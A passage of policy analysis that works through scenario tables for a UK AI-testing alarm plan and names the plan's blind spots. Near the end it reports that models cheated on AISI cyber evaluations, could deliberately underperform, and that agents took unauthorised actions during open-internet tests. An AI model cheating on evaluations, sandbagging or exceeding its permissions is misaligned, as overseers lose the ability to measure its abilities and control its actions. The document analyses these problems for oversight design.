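| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested releases, out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Developers refusing access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
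| Testing days granted | 92% | 69% | 90% | 94% | Q2 (false) |
| Unanswered serious findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Final safeguards tested | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | None |
| Serious flaws after release (tally) | 2 (0) | 3 (0) | 1 (0) | 2 (0) | None |

The alarm over testing time reaches the institute's director on 14 July. The evaluator finds in the log that the institute requested 110 days for seven models and received 76. For six of the models, it received 56 of the 60 days it requested. For the seventh, it requested 50 days instead of the usual ten because it was rebuilding a secure test environment, and the company granted 20.

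Without that model the figure is 93 per cent. The evaluator confirms the reason with both sides and publishes the explanation within a week. The alarm level stays at 75 per cent, but the log now separately records any extra time the institute needs for its own reasons. Such a delay is plausible because AISI changed the security of its evaluations after its testing incident of July 2026 and said that work remained.

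Dropping one model from the sum is not enough to clear an alarm. The evaluator also has to establish who caused the shortfall, because a company that cut the time for only its most dangerous model would produce much the same pattern.

### A year in which testing time shrinks and one company leaves

| Indicator | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested releases, out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Q3 |
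| Developers refusing access | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Q3 |
| Testing days granted | 88% | 71% | 55% | 40% | Q2 |
| Unanswered serious findings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Final safeguards tested | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 5 | Q3 |
| Serious flaws after release (tally) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 4 (1) | 5 (3) | Q4 |

In the second quarter the failing regime looks slightly better than the sound one. Its testing figure is 71 per cent against 69, and fewer flaws have emerged after release. The evaluator can tell them apart only from the log. In the failing regime the institute asked for ten days for each of seven models and received six to eight for each, or 50 of the 70 days requested. Leaving out the worst case raises the figure only to 73 per cent, so the alarm stands.

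On 9 August one company tells the institute it will submit no more models. The evaluator now has alarms on two links and certifies them that day, seven weeks before the deadline. With the regulations ready, the testing duty starts on 7 November 2027. If ministers need a new Act, it takes effect in November 2029, less than two months before serious harm becomes likely in the example.

The alarms over untested releases and final safeguards come with the October report, too late for the deadline. The alarm based on the count of flaws after release comes only in January 2028. It is still useful, because ministers will learn from it that the public is already exposed and that hospitals and energy companies need better defences before any law can help them.

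The indicator for unanswered findings never raises an alarm, although the regime is collapsing, because testers with four days find less than testers with ten and companies have fewer findings to answer. An evaluator who relied on that indicator alone would conclude that companies were responding perfectly, so evaluators should report the number of serious findings beside it. If that number falls from nine to two while testing time halves, the absence of unanswered findings means very little.

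Officials relying on a five-year review would have noticed nothing on 9 August. If the five years had started when the institute opened in November 2023, the review would be due in November 2028, 15 months after the company left. Officials preparing it in August 2027 would find signed agreements, no catastrophe and 15 models tested in six months. The institute had tested just over 30 in its first two years, so its rate of testing would seem to have doubled. Even the full year's total of 26 would look like a record, although the institute tested 31 in the regime that held. A 27-month lead time starting in November 2028 would end in February 2031, more than a year too late.

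### What the plan would miss

The plan's largest blind spot is a model that a company uses only internally. Every step the plan tracks starts from a release, so no indicator would change if a developer spent a year running a dangerous model on its own research. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on internal use among its ten gaps. The Hugging Face break-in began in a company's own test. A department could ask each developer whether it has an internal model that outscores everything it has released, but it could not check the answer without the kind of access METR has had.

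The plan would detect a developer that never signed only after its model was public. AISI can test such a model then, as it did with its American counterpart in July 2026, when it found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American systems on cyber tasks. If Kimi K3 had been ahead and its weights were already available to download, the plan's alarms would have come too late for any British testing duty to help.

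The indicators also measure access to models more than the quality of the tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, and it has found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to. A company could give the testers all the time they asked for, answer every finding and still release a model whose most dangerous ability never appeared in the tests. The count of flaws after release might eventually reveal this, but only once an outsider had found the ability.

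Finally, the plan treats more testing as better, although testing can itself do harm. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes giving agents open internet access with some safety filters off to measure what they could do for an attacker. eWeek reports that agents took unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs that July. If companies granted twice as many testing days under the same conditions, the plan would record an improvement even though the number of such incidents would probably rise.
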